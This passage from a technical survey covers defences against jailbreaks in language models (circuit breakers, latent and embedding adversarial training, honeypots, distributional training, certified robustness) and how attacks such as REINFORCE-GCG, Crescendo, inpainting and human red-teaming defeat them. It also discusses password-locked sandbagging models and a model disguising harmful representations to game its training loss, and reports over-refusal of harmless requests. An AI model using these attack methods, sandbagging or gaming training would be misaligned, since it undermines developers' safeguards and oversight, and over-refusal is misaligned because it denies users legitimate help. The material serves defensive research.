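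If the weights are public, an attacker may also be able to undo the training, because RR leaves the underlying ability in place. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studies models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Copying in an internal state recovered 99% of the hidden ability in the ordinary locked model but none in the model trained with RR. But the rerouted model performed almost as well as the original when given the password, and removing the adapter undid the rerouting.

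### Moving the state without stopping the answer

RR also works only if changing the activation's direction prevents the harmful answer, and the cosine loss doesn't guarantee that it will. In the earlier example, where the activation is $(4,3)$, the later layers might take the content of the harmful answer from the second number alone. Moving the activation to $(-3,4)$ reduces the loss to zero but raises the second number from 3 to 4, so the harmful answer may be as likely as before, or more so.

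Later layers can also adapt to the change. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) explains that two networks can compute the same function from different internal representations, as long as each network reads its own correctly. In Zou and colleagues' set-up, the layers after layer 20 are frozen, but layers 11 to 20 are trainable and could learn to read the changed activations from layer 10.

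Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, describe this as a risk of reward hacking: the model could shift or disguise its harmful representations without making harmful outputs much less likely. They therefore add a constraint on the likelihood of the harmful text itself. Let $\ell(x,y)$ be the average negative log-probability per token of an answer $y$ to a request $x$. The penalty is

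$$\max\big(0,\ \tau-\ell(x,y)\big)^2$$

so it disappears once the answer is unlikely enough. In a simpler defence that uses this penalty without rerouting, the default threshold $\tau$ is 5, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.7% per token. For the most harmful answers in Zou and colleagues' dataset, the original Llama 3 8B has an average $\ell$ of 1.56, or about 21% per token, which gives a penalty of about 11.8.

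The other part of their method concerns the answers that a model gives when its defences fail. A honeypot is an answer that looks harmful to an automated judge but contains nothing an attacker could use. Simko and colleagues generated such answers with an uncensored model and trained on them alongside the harmful ones. The cosine loss and the likelihood constraint apply to both kinds, so the model should avoid both. A further loss makes the honeypot $y_{\text{pot}}$ more likely than the harmful answer $y_{\text{harm}}$:

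$$-\log\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\beta\big[\ell(x,y_{\text{harm}})-\ell(x,y_{\text{pot}})-m\big]\Big)$$

The margin $m$ sets how much more likely the honeypot should be, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds.

They tested circuit breakers with and without these additions against two kinds of embedding attack. The targeted attack optimises 10 or 20 extra vectors separately for each request, to make the model begin a particular harmful answer. The shared-prefix attack optimises two vectors over the whole harmful training dataset and puts the same two in front of every request. The table gives success rates according to the HarmBench classifier (HB) and StrongREJECT (SR).

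| Model and attack | HB: undefended | HB: RR | HB: RR with honeypots | SR: undefended | SR: RR | SR: RR with honeypots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, targeted | 78.0% | 48.8% | 30.5% | 43.0% | 12.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B, targeted | 68.0% | 50.0% | 14.6% | 44.0% | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, shared prefix | 100% | 80.0% | 100% | 70.0% | 59.0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B, shared prefix | 98.0% | 80.0% | 63.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% | 31.0% |

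The additions helped both models against targeted attacks, according to these two judges. A third judge, WildGuard, measured no change on Llama 3 and a rise from 73.2% to 95.1% on Qwen 3. WildGuard flags almost all honeypots as harmful, so this rise is less concerning than the figures suggest. A model told to count only answers with usable instructions measured a drop from 12.2% to 7.3% on Llama 3 and from 6.1% to 2.4% on Qwen 3. However, Simko and colleagues chose the honeypot settings that did best under embedding attacks, so the gains might be smaller under new attacks.

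The experiment doesn't show how much the likelihood constraint contributed, because the researchers never added it to RR without the honeypots. Their listed default settings for circuit breakers also give direct training on harmful answers a weight of zero, so it's unclear how strongly the constraint applied to those answers. The penalty without rerouting gave mixed results against targeted attacks. On Qwen 3, it allowed fewer successes than RR according to the HarmBench classifier (39.4% vs. 50.0%) but more according to StrongREJECT (22.1% vs. 6.1%).

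The shared-prefix attack is the harder test because the attacker trains directly on detailed harmful answers. On Llama 3, the additions removed the protection RR had given, and using the same two vectors for every request was enough to get an answer that the HarmBench classifier labelled harmful every time. Simko and colleagues suggest that honeypot defences may need further training to resist this kind of tampering.

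## How the trained models fare against jailbreaks written in text

The developers' own tests of CAT, LAT and RR models mostly used attacks that predated the defences. Other researchers have since tried multi-turn conversations and newer attacks, including adaptive ones, which the attacker designs or tunes against a particular defence. The defended models usually still resist automated single-turn attacks better than the originals, but the strongest of these attacks succeed much more often than the developers' tests suggested. Experienced human testers jailbroke the best-known LAT and RR models on more than half of all requests.

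This evidence comes from small open models and may not hold for the much larger models of 2026. Most of the tests use versions of Llama 3 8B. The largest defended model is Qwen2.5 14B, and the most recent is Qwen 3 8B, from 2025. None of the comparisons includes the newer target-free LAT.

### Single-turn attacks with a better objective

A model trained with circuit breakers can write the agreeing phrase that GCG targets and then break off, so the search can reach its goal without obtaining any harmful help. Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, criticised the original evaluation for relying on attacks that force particular tokens. When they changed the attack's target token sequences, they found what they called moderate vulnerability.

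They also found that the refusal rate on harmless but suspicious-sounding requests from OR-Bench rose from 4% to 38.5%. In the original evaluation, Zou and colleagues had measured a much smaller rise on real users' requests, few of which sound dangerous.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, replaced the fixed phrase with an objective that depends on the model's whole answer. The attacker looks for the prompt $\tilde x$ that maximises

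$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(y\mid \tilde x)}\big[R(y)\big]$$

where $y$ is an answer that the model might give to the prompt and $R(y)$ is a harm score between 0 and 1 from the HarmBench classifier. At each step, the attacker collects up to four answers. They include a random one, the model's most likely one, and a harmful one from earlier in the search if there is any. Each answer gets the weight

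$$w_i=R(y_i)-\text{average score of the other answers}$$

and the attacker changes the prompt to make answers with positive weights more likely and answers with negative weights less likely. For example, if three answers score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, their weights are 0.75, -0.45 and -0.30. The search then moves towards whatever harmful answer this particular model is inclined to give, even if it starts differently from the phrase that GCG would have chosen.

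The researchers changed only GCG's objective and tested the attack on 200 HarmBench requests. The success rate rose from 35% to 73% on the undefended Llama 3 8B and from 2% to 23% on the circuit breaker model. The low rate under ordinary GCG was therefore partly due to the attacker's poor objective. Another experiment on the undefended model supports this explanation, because even random token swaps did much better than ordinary GCG once the attacker used the new objective to choose among them.

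Geisler and colleagues also report a 50% success rate against the circuit breaker, but only on requests where the attack had already worked against the undefended model. The attacker started from the harmful answers that model had given. If those requests are the 73% mentioned above, the success rate on the full set is about 36%. The same classifier guided the search and scored the results, so some of the successes may result from its mistakes. The circuit breaker also often began to stutter late in its answers, which could make them less useful to an attacker.

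*Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* describes a different attack that reached a similar rate. Its objective explicitly deactivates the model's safety feature while the attacker searches for a prompt, and the resulting prompts work for many requests and on many models. They succeeded 25% of the time against circuit breakers, compared with 2.5% for GCG with full access to the weights. The method succeeded more often against two commercial models, GPT-4o (76%) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (90%).

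### An attacker that learns from its failures

Simko and colleagues, who developed the honeypot defence, also trained a language model to write jailbreaks. The design follows work by Nasr and colleagues (2025). The attacking model rewrites a request, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the attacking model's weights to favour the kinds of prompt that scored well. PAIR also responds to a judge's scores, but it doesn't change the attacking model's weights. Simko and colleagues' attacker stores its best attempts and can draw on a library of existing jailbreaks.

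They ran this attack on 205 requests against circuit breakers they had trained themselves. The table gives success rates according to the HarmBench classifier, StrongREJECT, and a larger model prompted to count only answers with usable instructions.

| Model | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | Usable instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, undefended | 83.9% | 76.8% | 66.3% |
| Llama 3 8B with RR | 38.1% | 24.7% | 12.7% |
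| Llama 3 8B with RR and honeypots | 46.8% | 33.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B, undefended | 72.2% | 64.3% | 60.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B with RR | 65.4% | 49.2% | 44.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B with RR and honeypots | 53.2% | 42.5% | 8.3% |

RR cut the rate of usable answers by about four fifths on Llama 3, but by only about a quarter on Qwen 3. Zou and colleagues developed RR on Mistral and Llama 3, and it may need different settings on other models. Another judge, WildGuard, classified at least 95% of attacks as successful on both models, with or without RR, so by its standard RR gave little or no protection.

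Simko and colleagues tested text attacks with the honeypot settings they had chosen under embedding attacks. On Llama 3, those settings made the circuit breaker less robust, according to all three judges in the table. On Qwen 3, they made it more robust, and human raters agreed, scoring the answers' usefulness to an attacker at 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.95 for the circuit breaker without honeypots.

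The researchers also built a version of the attacker that writes the first 50 characters of the target's reply. An ordinary chat window doesn't allow this, so a user limited to typing prompts might do less well.

### Human testers in conversation

Li and colleagues ran the largest test with people, in which testers attacked four defences on 240 HarmBench requests. At least two people, and then GPT-4o, had to confirm each jailbreak. The GPT-4o check removed about 11% of the jailbreaks that people had approved on the RR and LAT models, so the reported rates are conservative.

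For comparison, the researchers ran six automated single-turn attacks, including GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN. They counted a request as jailbroken if any of the six succeeded.

| Defence | Best single automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |

DERTA trains a model to switch to a refusal at any point in an answer and doesn't alter its internal states. Human testers succeeded more often than the six automated attacks combined, by 19.6 percentage points on DERTA, 43.4 on RR and 65.4 on LAT. The gap was wider for RR and LAT, the two defences that work on hidden activations, mainly because the automated attacks did poorly against them.

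The automated attacks also did not show which of these two defences was stronger. Their combined successes against RR and LAT differed by four requests out of 240, while the human testers' differed by 57. Cygnet is a proprietary model that also uses circuit breaking. Its developers had reported no successes for ordinary text attacks, but the human testers jailbroke it on 70.4% of requests, a higher rate than for the openly released RR model.

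The experiment can't isolate the effect of having several turns, because human testers could also invent new approaches, react to the model's answers, start again and change how random those answers were. The testers weren't the same for every defence, and their experience varied. Li and colleagues also didn't test the undefended Llama 3 in the same way, so the table can't show how much RR and LAT slowed the testers down. One tester thought the LAT model was only slightly harder to break than ordinary Llama 3 and that the same tactics worked on both. Successful jailbreaks took 17.3 minutes on average for LAT and 13.9 for RR.

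Testers reported that the RR model tended to produce gibberish when certain terms came up, even in legitimate questions, and that one such reply spoiled the rest of the conversation. They therefore got further when they avoided those terms. RR seems to be more than a word filter, since a reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Breaking Circuit Breakers* reported that the model also rejected a harmful question without any such term, as well as French translations of harmful requests. The LAT model didn't produce gibberish, but it often cut off a partly harmful answer and then kept refusing, sometimes even when the next question was harmless. One tester said that all these models were too cautious for an ordinary user to want them.

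### Crescendo and the effect of earlier text

An automated conversation can also defeat a circuit breaker. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran Crescendo with one language model writing the messages and another judging whether the attack had succeeded. They made 20 attempts at each of ten harmful objectives, allowing up to ten turns and up to ten returns to an earlier point to try a different message. The attack succeeded 54.2% of the time against the Llama 3 circuit breaker, only slightly less often than against the original model. In Zou and colleagues' own tests, the average attack success rate was 3.8%.

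The 54.2% figure depends on an automated scorer whose judgments of what counted as a successful jailbreak sometimes differed from the researchers'. For this reason, the researchers manually conducted the five conversations in which the circuit breaker's activations looked mostly benign.

With these five, they also measured how the activations changed with the length of the conversation. They gave the model the same final answer each time, preceded by only the last exchange, then the last two, and so on up to the full conversation. Their classifier then labelled the activation at each token of the answer as harmful or benign. In most of the conversations, the share of tokens labelled harmful dropped sharply when they added the second-to-last exchange, and it tended to fall further as they added more. The undefended Llama 3 showed the same trend. One conversation, about firearms, didn't show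 the sharp drop, perhaps because its topic was unlike the harmful examples used to train the classifier.

Splitting the conversation into turns seems to matter little. When the researchers pasted the whole conversation into a single user message, the classifier's labels were nearly identical and the jailbreak generally still worked. So the earlier text has this effect whether or not the model wrote it. Crescendo is a practical way to build that text because the model supplies most of the content.

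Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model stays in a benign state across turns because no single message is openly harmful. The classifier is limited evidence for this, because it was trained only on single exchanges and its labels for long conversations are extrapolations. But RR also trains on single exchanges, and a model that learned to recognise harm from them could fail in the same way as the classifier.

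### Whether attacks on internal states predict attacks in text

If embedding and latent attacks were reliable stand-ins for the worst text attack, developers could use them to find weaknesses before anyone discovered the corresponding prompts. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), several of whom also helped develop latent adversarial training (LAT), tested this idea on a large set of models in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

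They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B, including RR and LAT combined with another unlearning method, RMU. They saved eight versions of the model during each training run and added one released by another group, for 65 models in all. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five text attacks and six attacks that tamper with the model. The tampering attacks shifted the embeddings or the hidden activations at layer 5, removed some of the weights, or briefly retrained the model on harmless or hazardous text.

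Each attack had to use the same shift for every question. An attacker who can choose a new shift for each question may force the model to output an answer it hasn't stored, as Fort's experiments showed. A single shift that works on many questions can't contain all their answers, so its success is better evidence that the model still stores the knowledge.

The table gives the accuracy on multiple-choice questions for the best version from each method. Guessing would give 25%.

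| Model | Without attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |

RR withstood the text attacks very well, but tampering brought back nearly all the knowledge. Adding LAT to RMU didn't help here, although Sheshadri and colleagues had found that LAT improved unlearning in other models. The good results against text are provisional because all five text attacks were limited to a single turn. Li and colleagues had human testers attack a version of Llama 3 unlearned with RMU over several turns. On 43 biology questions, the testers' success rate at recovering answers was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

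Across the 65 models, the success of embedding and latent attacks rose with the success of text attacks. This is weaker evidence than 65 independent observations would be, because most of the models are successive versions from the same eight training runs. Che and colleagues acknowledge this and don't use their $p$-values as formal tests. A model that has barely lost its knowledge may also reveal it under any attack, which would produce a correlation even if the attacks exploited different weaknesses. Beyer and colleagues' larger comparison has the same problem, because asking the model directly was also a good predictor there.

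Text attacks predicted each other's success rates better than tampering attacks did, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.97. Correlations involving tampering attacks varied more and were generally weaker. Adding tampering attacks didn't consistently improve predictions of how text attacks did on average. It did improve predictions of how well the most successful text attack did on each model, raising the correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83 with four attacks as predictors. The embedding attack appeared in two of the five best sets of three predictors, but the attack on hidden activations appeared in none.

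A harder test used a text attack that the UK AI Security Institute kept secret from the people who trained the models. The correlations were weaker for this attack. They remained clear only for removing weights and retraining on harmless text, both of which alter the model's weights instead of shifting its internal states.

The stronger of two kinds of retraining attack did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as the institute's secret attack on 60. Che and colleagues suggest using retraining attacks for cautious estimates of the worst case. However, these estimates aren't a sound bound, because they were too low for five models under the secret attack.

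There is less evidence on jailbreaks. The researchers attacked nine versions of Llama 3 8B, including the released LAT and RR models, and found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and the success of single-turn text attacks. With nine models, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Tampering success did correlate well with the success of Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack. But one of the nine models was an uncensored version that complies with harmful requests, and one such outlier can strongly influence a correlation in a small sample.

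The honeypot study shows that an embedding attack can also greatly underestimate a model's vulnerability to text attacks. On the Qwen 3 circuit breaker, Simko and colleagues measured StrongREJECT success rates of 6.1% for the targeted embedding attack and 49.2% for the text attack. The embedding attack aimed at a fixed harmful opening, while the text attacker could rewrite the whole request and learned directly from the judge's scores. A larger space of attacks doesn't help if the search has the wrong objective. Schwinn and Geisler had also shown that the search matters when they raised an embedding attack's success rate to 100%, mainly by improving the search and giving it more attempts.

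### Two sources of error

Hu and colleagues offer an explanation for why models that resist GCG can fail when someone merely rewrites a request in the past tense or translates it. They start from the risk that a defender would ideally reduce:

$$R_{\text{pop}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of prompts and answers in natural language, limited to harmful answers, and $\Delta$ is the perturbation set. Training replaces $q$ with a finite list of examples, which gives a different risk, $R_{\text{train}}$. It also replaces the true maximum around each example with the worst point that a gradient search finds, which gives a third number, $R_{\text{found}}$. The amount by which the training result understates the ideal risk is therefore

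$$R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{found}}=(R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{train}})+(R_{\text{train}}-R_{\text{found}})$$

The first bracket is the error from prompts missing from the data, and the second is the error from an imperfect search near the prompts in the data.

Suppose that half of all harmful requests are commands and half are in the past tense, but the training data contains only commands. Let the loss be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Failures exist near 6% of the commands and 40% of the past-tense requests, but the training attack finds them near only 2% of the commands. The ideal risk is then 23%, the training risk is 6%, and the attack's estimate is 2%. An attack that found every failure near the commands would close only 4 points of the 21-point gap between the estimate and the ideal risk. The other 17 points come from the absence of past-tense requests in the training data.

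Most work on CAT and LAT has focused on the search within the perturbation set, but Hu and colleagues argue that the data is now the larger problem. Their account also fits the results of the conversation tests, since the harmful examples for RR are single exchanges, but this doesn't prove that missing data caused those results. A direct test would be to train on harmful conversations and see whether the models then resist new ones.

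### Distributional adversarial training

Hu and colleagues aim to reduce both errors with distributional adversarial training (DAT), in which they generate many natural prompts for each harmful answer and then apply CAT to them.

A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, so it can generate a prompt for a given answer, which is hard for an ordinary model that writes from left to right. Hu and colleagues give a diffusion model, LLaDA 8B, a harmful answer and have it fill in a prompt that could have led to it. For each harmful behaviour in HarmBench's training set, they generate 1,000 prompts this way, try them on the model they want to defend, and keep the 16 that draw the most harmful answers, as scored by StrongREJECT. This gives 1,600 training prompts.

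Training on these prompts works as in CAT, except that the utility loss keeps the model's predictions on ordinary conversations close to the original model's.

They compared DAT with earlier defences on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests. Best-of-N tries many random alterations of a prompt. The repeated request attack samples several answers to the unaltered request. The inpainting attack uses prompts that a diffusion model has filled in, as in DAT's training. A request counts as jailbroken by an attack if any of the model's answers scores above 0.5 on StrongREJECT. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

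| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Repeated request | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| RR | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

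This test is independent for LAT and RR but not for CAT, two of whose developers also worked on DAT. Fluent prompts from the inpainting attack defeated every earlier defence on at least 77% of requests, even though these defences had nearly stopped GCG. The attack needs no gradients from the target model. Its prompts made for the undefended Llama 3 also transferred to other models, including the LAT and RR versions, much better than prompts from GCG or Best-of-N did.

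Best-of-N succeeded on 56% of requests against RR but on none against CAT or LAT, which both train against an attacker. RR's training doesn't search for prompts that make the model fail, so an attacker who samples many variations may find one that works.

The row for diffusion prompts without embedding attacks supports the division into two sources of error. Training on these prompts alone protected the model against inpainting but left it vulnerable to Best-of-N, while CAT alone protected it against Best-of-N but left it vulnerable to inpainting. DAT largely stopped both attacks. On Qwen2.5 14B, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests after DAT, compared with 93% after CAT and 75% after MixAT with GCG.

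DAT's training prompts come from the same method as the inpainting attack, which is the main reservation about its results. On Llama 3, DAT did about as well as CAT against the other four attacks, so nearly all its advantage there comes from the attack that most resembles its training. The main comparison leaves out multi-turn conversations, as well as past-tense and translated requests, the failures that motivated the work. DAT may have taught the model to handle natural prompts in general, or mostly the prompts that this kind of generator writes.

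Two further experiments show that both the number and the choice of prompts matter. Increasing the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of inpainting from 54% to 22%. When the researchers trained on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 prompts instead of the 16 most effective, the success rate was 61%, so a single effective prompt per behaviour gave better protection than 16 ineffective ones.

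DAT didn't lower Llama 3's score on the MMLU knowledge test, but its helpfulness score on XSTest fell from 66% to 46%. CAT, LAT and MixAT lowered the helpfulness score to about the same level. RR kept it at 67%, but RR's training data includes XSTest, so that score is weak evidence of how the model handles other harmless requests. On Qwen2.5, the helpfulness score fell from 75% to 46% with DAT and to 54% with CAT.

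### What the theorem guarantees

Hu and colleagues prove that training on generated prompts can approximate the ideal risk if the generator is faithful. The theorem measures faithfulness by the total variation distance between the true distribution $q$ of prompts for an answer $y$ and the generator's distribution $p$:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac12\sum_x\big|q(x\mid y)-p(x\mid y)\big|$$

This is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no prompts in common. Suppose that the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ on average over harmful answers, and that the worst-case loss around any prompt always lies between $-M$ and $M$. Then

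$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

where $R_{\text{diff}}$ is the risk on the generator's prompts. The proof is short. For a given answer, the two risks differ by the sum of $(q-p)$ times the loss. Since the loss is never larger than $M$ in size, this sum is at most $M\sum_x|q-p|$, which equals $2M$ times the distance.

The bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small, and measuring $\varepsilon$ would require the true distribution of harmful prompts, which nobody has. If 30% of the natural prompts for each answer are in languages that the generator never writes, then $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.3. With losses between -1 and 1, the two risks could then differ by 0.6 or more. The actual training loss may have a much wider range, because it uses logarithms of probabilities, which are very large negative numbers when a probability is close to zero.

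The risk in the theorem is also an average over prompts, so the guarantee is quite different from region coverage. If a model fails on one natural prompt in 10,000, its average failure rate is only 0.01%, but someone who tries 10,000 random prompts has a 63% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who chooses prompts deliberately will probably need fewer.

The training procedure doesn't quite match the theorem either. The theorem concerns everything the generator might write, but DAT trains on 1,600 prompts. It also selects them for effectiveness, so they no longer follow the generator's distribution. This selection helped in the experiments, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

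The largest mismatch is in the perturbation set. As in their CAT runs, Hu and colleagues set no radius for DAT and limit only the number of attack steps, so an attacker could in principle replace the embeddings of a 20-token prompt with any other 20 vectors. Every 20-token prompt then has the same perturbation set and, for a given harmful answer, the same true worst case. That worst case is probably bad, because attacks with no limit on shift size broke every model in earlier tests. The ideal risk may therefore stay high even when the loss found in training is low.

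In practice, the attacker stays fairly close to its starting point because it takes a limited number of steps. In the original version of CAT, it takes ten steps that each change each number in the embedding by at most $\alpha$, so no number can move by more than $10\alpha$. These limits form a box around each training prompt, and new prompts help by giving the attacker new places to start.

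## Certified regions in language models

Researchers have proved region coverage for some models that process text, mostly small classifiers, which assign a label such as "positive" or "negative" to a text instead of writing an answer. A region usually consists of all the texts an attacker can make by replacing words with similar ones.

### A box around every allowed word

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let an attacker replace every word of a film review with any of up to eight similar words. The median review then has about $10^{31}$ versions, too many to test individually. For each word, the software looks up the embeddings of all the allowed alternatives and records the smallest and largest value of each number $j$:

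$$\ell_j=\min_{w\in S}\phi(w)_j,\qquad u_j=\max_{w\in S}\phi(w)_j$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed words, including the original, and $\phi(w)$ is the embedding of $w$. These limits define a box that contains every allowed word. Interval bound propagation then uses the boxes for all the words to compute a range for the network's output scores. If the correct label scores highest even in the worst case within that range, the network classifies every allowed version of the review correctly.

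A one-word review is enough to work this out by hand. Let the embeddings have two numbers, and let the network compute

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\quad \text{score}=h_2-h_1-0.5$$

It labels the review positive if the score is above zero.

| Word | Embedding | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (2, 1) | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| fine | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
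| great | (3, 2) | 1 | 5 | 3.5 |

Suppose the attacker can only replace "good" with "fine". In the box, $x_1$ ranges from 1 to 2 and $x_2$ is always 1, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $h_2$ between 2 and 3. The score is therefore at least $2-1-0.5=0.5$, which certifies the review.

If "great" is also allowed, $x_1$ runs from 1 to 3 and $x_2$ from 1 to 2. Then $h_1$ can reach 2 and $h_2$ can be as low as 2, so the lower limit on the score is -0.5 and the network is no longer certified. Yet the network labels all three words correctly, and the true minimum over the box is 1.5. The limit is too low because the interval calculation combines a value of $h_1$ that requires $x_1=3$ with a value of $h_2$ that requires $x_1=1$.

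To tighten such bounds, Jia and colleagues added the upper bound on the loss to the training objective. They also trained a layer that rearranges the word embeddings so that the allowed alternatives fit their box more closely. The table compares this method with training on randomly substituted words. Accuracy under attack is measured with a genetic algorithm that searches for harmful substitutions, so the true worst-case accuracy lies between the last two columns.

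| Task and model | Training | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, convolutional network | ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| | random substitutions | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| | bound in the loss | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Sentence pairs, attention model | random substitutions | 70.8% | 1.4% |
| | bound in the loss | 73.7% | 72.4% |

The bounds for the sentence-pair model trained on random substitutions are too loose to show whether it is nearly as robust as the certified one or hardly robust at all. Certified training lowered the review model's ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81%.

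*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applies the same technique to character changes as well as synonyms. It first encloses the alternative inputs in a simplex, a shape with those inputs at its corners, which fits them more tightly than a box.

### Why attention loosens the bounds

Transformers are harder to certify because attention multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain values. Jia and colleagues derived interval rules for this. The largest possible weight on position $c$ combines the highest score there with the lowest scores everywhere else:

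$$\frac{e^{u_c}}{e^{u_c}+\sum_{j\ne c}e^{\ell_j}}$$

Suppose a model mixes the values at two positions, both exactly 10, and each attention score lies between -1 and 1. The weights always add up to 1, so the result is exactly 10. But interval arithmetic bounds each weight separately, between 0.12 and 0.88, so it includes cases where both are low or both are high and gives a range from 2.4 to 17.6.

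Later layers start from these wide ranges and widen them further. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval propagation gave no usable result for BERT, a standard text transformer, because the bounds grow exponentially with depth.

In *NLP Verification* (2024), Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues survey the field and list two more precise methods for transformers, from 2020 and 2021. Both methods certified small balls around word embeddings in models with around a million parameters. More recent work targets larger models. For example, *ZonoGPT* (2026) proposes a method for verifying large GPT models.

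### Texts of unlimited length

Recurrent and state-space models read one token at a time and store what they have read in a state of fixed size. Uncertainty about each token enters this state and may grow as the text continues. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, analyses a small classifier of toxic comments with the update

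$$x_t=Ax_{t-1}+Bu_t$$

where $x_t$ is the state and $u_t$ the embedding of token $t$. Let $a$ be the largest row sum of absolute values in the matrix $A$. If an attacker can shift every number in every embedding by up to $\delta$, the uncertainty in the state after $t$ tokens is at most

$$\delta\,\|B\|_\infty\,\frac{1-a^t}{1-a}$$

The ordinary classifier had $a=1.091$, for which the fraction reaches about 2,900 after 64 tokens. Thapliyal added a training penalty that reduced $a$ to 0.999, which lowers the fraction to 62. At $\delta=0.0001$, the penalty raised the certified share of correctly classified comments from 41% to 59%, but a typical typo moves a word's embedding further than this, so the certified region around a comment may contain no other comment. At $\delta=0.001$, the certified share was 26%, compared with 0.3% for the ordinary classifier.

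Thapliyal also built a jailbreak detector, which the proof does not cover. An attack that shifted embeddings within a small ball failed on all 20 harmful prompts. But replacing at most ten tokens got 93% of 30 plain harmful requests past the detector, and all 30 when the attacker used gradients. The same substitutions failed on requests wrapped in jailbreak templates. A search can therefore find no successful attack within a small ball even when the model fails after a few tokens are changed.

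A simple logistic regression detected harmful prompts at least as well. Thapliyal argues that the regression can't be certified, but its score is linear in the average embedding, so shifts of up to $\delta$ can change it by at most $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute weights.

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) certifies models whose state numbers each follow $h_t=a_th_{t-1}+u_t$, with $a_t$ between 0 and 1. Given the ranges of $a_t$ and $u_t$, repeating this step does not make the bounds looser. Repeated steps do loosen the bounds if the state rotates, because each tilted box must be enclosed in a larger upright one. In one of the paper's examples, shifts of up to $\varepsilon$ never move the true state more than about $4.7\varepsilon$ from zero, but the interval bound reaches about $23{,}000\varepsilon$ after 50 steps.

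They trained small models on film reviews preceded by a passage of neutral text, which could repeat any number of times. An attacker could replace words with synonyms throughout, choosing differently in each repetition. The best model, a simple recurrent network called a minGRU, classified 83.7% of unaltered reviews correctly. For 72.2% of reviews, the certificate held for every number of repetitions. Ordinary models had 85.8% to 90.8% accuracy but no certificates under synonym substitution, so the minGRU was about 2 to 7 percentage points less accurate than they were.

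The certified share is close to the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues reached in 2019, although the two tests aren't directly comparable. The advance is in the length of the text, and it is narrow. Each certificate covers one repeated passage. No review was certified when the preceding text could be any sequence drawn from a set of eight tokens. The models have only two layers, and training also limited how long they could retain information. After 4,096 further neutral words, the best models retained no detectable evidence of the review.

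### Certifying a vote

Randomised smoothing doesn't require computing bounds inside the network, so it works on much larger models. It makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs the model on each, and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this vote and not to the model's answer on the original text. Casadio and colleagues list tests on transformers with about a billion parameters, but certifying one text took between 5,000 and about 30,000 samples.

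Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, apply smoothing to large language models. From a text of $n$ words, the software keeps $s$ at random and replaces the rest with synonyms. If an attacker has changed at most $d$ words, the theorem limits the change in any label's share of the vote to $\gamma\Delta$, where

$$\Delta=1-\binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}$$

is the chance that at least one changed word is among those kept. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, describes how stable the replacement step is.

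For example, suppose a text has 20 words with 4 kept, there are two possible labels, $\gamma=1$, and the right label has at least 90% of the vote. Changing one word gives $\Delta=0.20$, which leaves the right label with at least 70%. Changing two gives $\Delta=0.37$, which leaves it with at least 53%, so it still wins. Changing three gives $\Delta=0.51$, which could lower its share to 39%, so the certificate covers up to two changed words.

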